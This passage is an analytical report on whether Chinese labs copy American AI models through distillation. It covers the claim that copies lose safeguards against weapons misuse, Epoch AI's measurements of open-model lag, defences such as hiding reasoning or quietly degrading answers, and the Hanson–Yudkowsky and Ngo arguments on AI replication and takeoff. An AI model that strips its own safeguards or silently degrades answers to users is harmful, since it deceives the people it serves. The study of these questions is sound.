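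Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents shows that the practice is common, but the documented cases are often small. In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and made 10,750 examples for fine-tuning a Qwen model with 72 billion weights. Most of that model's knowledge already came from Alibaba's pretraining.

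Copying probably helped some companies a good deal with particular skills, mainly programming and tool use, but it probably explains much less of their models' general ability. A proper test would require training the same base model twice, once with the American models' answers and once without. The companies could do this, but nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

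### The claim that copies lack safeguards

Anthropic is also concerned that abilities could spread without their safeguards. It argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using Claude to develop biological weapons or attack computers. The danger would be greater if the copier published the weights. In an April memo reported by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that distillation also lets foreign developers deliberately strip out security protocols.

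Neither claim comes with measurements of the models in question. The experiments on conditional rules described earlier make the loss plausible, but a developer that copies a model can also train its own refusals. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude to write answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to teach its own models to avoid censored topics. DeepSeek therefore seems able to control what its models decline to discuss. Whether a Chinese model refuses to help with a weapon may depend more on the refusals its developer chose to add than on those it inherited.

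### The lag of open models

Another way to estimate how fast abilities spread is to measure how long other developers take to match the leaders. Epoch AI did this in May 2026 for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most of the strongest ones are Chinese. Epoch compared models using a score that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. On average, the open-weight models were four months and 8 points behind. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

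The measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch compares two models' scores repeatedly to allow for uncertainty, and treats the models as level if the open one comes out ahead at least 5% of the time. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Google's Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5).

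The lag also varies between abilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch warns that its own estimate has this problem, and that leading companies sometimes don't release their best models. The lag behind those companies' best models, including unreleased ones, could therefore be considerably longer than four months.

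Effective distillation should produce a short lag, but a short lag could also have other causes. Developers read the same papers, and Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses how laboratories with less computing power can keep up by replicating others' innovations, which doesn't require access to the other laboratories' models. Hiring also spreads knowledge, though it may mostly help the leaders. According to Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

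The difference in computing power further complicates the comparison. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation used for GPT-5, though it labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models' scores are less than two points apart. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5, so Moonshot could have saved computation by learning from American models, by using better methods that had appeared in the meantime, or both.

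The change in the lag over time doesn't identify the main cause either. Epoch found an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and the lag was slightly longer in 2026, at four months, when the alleged campaigns were well under way. This increase is only weak evidence against distillation as the main cause, because the lag might have grown even more without it.

Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation were part of the reason (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). The new chip rule took effect the same month, and the same person expected it to delay the model further. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become a year or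 more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the lag now grows, it will be hard to tell how much of the change comes from the chip rule and how much from safeguards against distillation.

### Defences against copying

A developer can make its model's outputs less useful to a copier by hiding the reasoning trace and showing only the answer, or the answer with a short summary. This is likely to work, because imitating ChatGPT's brief answers in 2023 mostly changed a model's style, whereas training on R1's full traces greatly improved a model's mathematics. Lambert thinks the data would be very hard to train on without the actual reasoning tokens. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot tried to obtain Claude's reasoning anyway. Hiding the reasoning also prevents honest users from checking how the model reached its answer.

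The three US agencies also recommend altering the answers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), providers could vary their responses to suspected copiers, limit the depth of reasoning, make the style inconsistent, or send the requests to a weaker model without telling the customer.

These are recommendations, and the agencies don't report testing them. Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether they would work. Huang and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style in GPT-OSS's answers made Qwen3-8B worse at programming, so a deliberate mismatch in style might do real damage. But the same answers improved Qwen3-8B's base model. Guha and colleagues also found that filtering out wrong answers barely helped a student model, so a few bad answers in a large collection may do little harm. Altered answers could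 also hurt a legitimate customer whom the provider has wrongly flagged and who wouldn't know why the model had become worse.

Tracing where a model's training data came from may help a company prove copying. Some Chinese models generate text identifying themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's output, but that output need not have been collected in a deliberate campaign. DeepSeek, for example, found web pages full of answers from OpenAI's models in its pretraining data. Hidden statistical traces, of the kind that cause subliminal learning, seem a poor way to identify copying between companies because they transfer weakly, if at all, between models with different origins. The copier's records would be much better evidence, but a company hiding its sources has no reason to share them.

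Account checks and traffic monitoring have had clearer success, since Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. The best evidence that defences slow copiers is the report about Z.AI, which relies on a single anonymous source. Lambert doubts that providers can completely block distillation as long as they sell outside developers access to their best models. A company could offer a model only inside its own products, but it would lose an important part of its business.

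Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that if the defences did succeed, the setback would be temporary and would hurt independent laboratories most. Large technology companies have plenty of data of their own. They could also learn from the best open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once people have downloaded them.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on sharing what AI has learned

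In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a single AI project might suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world. They disagreed partly about how easily AI systems could pass on what they learn to each other. If this is easy, a breakthrough in one place soon helps everyone, and a lasting lead is harder to get.

Yudkowsky argued in *Permitted Possibilities, & Locality* (2008) that differences in design would be a major barrier to sharing learned content between AI systems. Even two copies of the same program would have trouble if they learned separately. Each would form its own internal concept of an apple, for example, and neither could read the other's without a common language designed for sharing concepts. He noted that AI developers at the time could not buy learned content and plug it into their systems.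 Hanson replied in *Shared AI Wins* (2008) that new technologies often begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on standards. He expected systems that could share with many others to outcompete those that couldn't.

The evidence on weights mostly supports Yudkowsky. Networks with different starting points store the same ability in different places, and even specialised models built from the same base model can perform badly when merged. Distillation avoids this problem because the student only has to reproduce the teacher's behaviour, not interpret its internal concepts, and human language has proved a good enough common format. Developers have also settled on similar network designs and a small number of popular base models, much as Hanson expected. Anyone can now download learned content and build on it.

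The evidence on copying isn't enough to establish Hanson's conclusion. A leader can leave rivals with nothing to distil by hiding reasoning traces or keeping its best model for internal use. The size of the gap also depends on the speed of progress. An 8-point gap with a four-month lag works out to about 2 points per month. If the leaders' progress became five times as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would be 40 points. Yudkowsky expected AI to speed up its own improvement dramatically, and the evidence on copying can't show whether it will.

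### Ngo on replication and cultural learning

In *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo also argued that once developers have one AI with human-level general ability, they can copy it with all its skills and knowledge, using much less computation than the original training took. A large group of copies could divide a hard problem into parts to do work that one copy couldn't. The copies could also learn from one another's discoveries. Ngo called this cultural learning, and pointed out that it had allowed human civilisation to grow so quickly.

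Copying an AI system's weights file takes minutes, and the copy has all the original's abilities. A new employee, by contrast, needs months of training, even at a company with many experts. Each copy still needs processors to run on, so the available hardware limits how many can run at once.

The evidence for cultural learning is more mixed. Copies of a model can average changes to their weights during a coordinated training run, as Hinton emphasises, but they normally learn nothing from one another while people are using them. They could share written notes instead, and a stronger model's notes did help a weaker one on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. But Astra did much worse when it had to rely mainly on its own notes, which suggests that another model reading them would also miss a lot. Distillation could put one copy's discovery into the weights of all the others, though it seems to work better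 for skills than for new facts.

Ngo's argument also depends on many copies achieving more together than one could alone. Easy copying makes such a group possible, but is little evidence of how well it would cooperate. Identical copies share weaknesses, so if one fails at a problem, a thousand may fail for the same reason.
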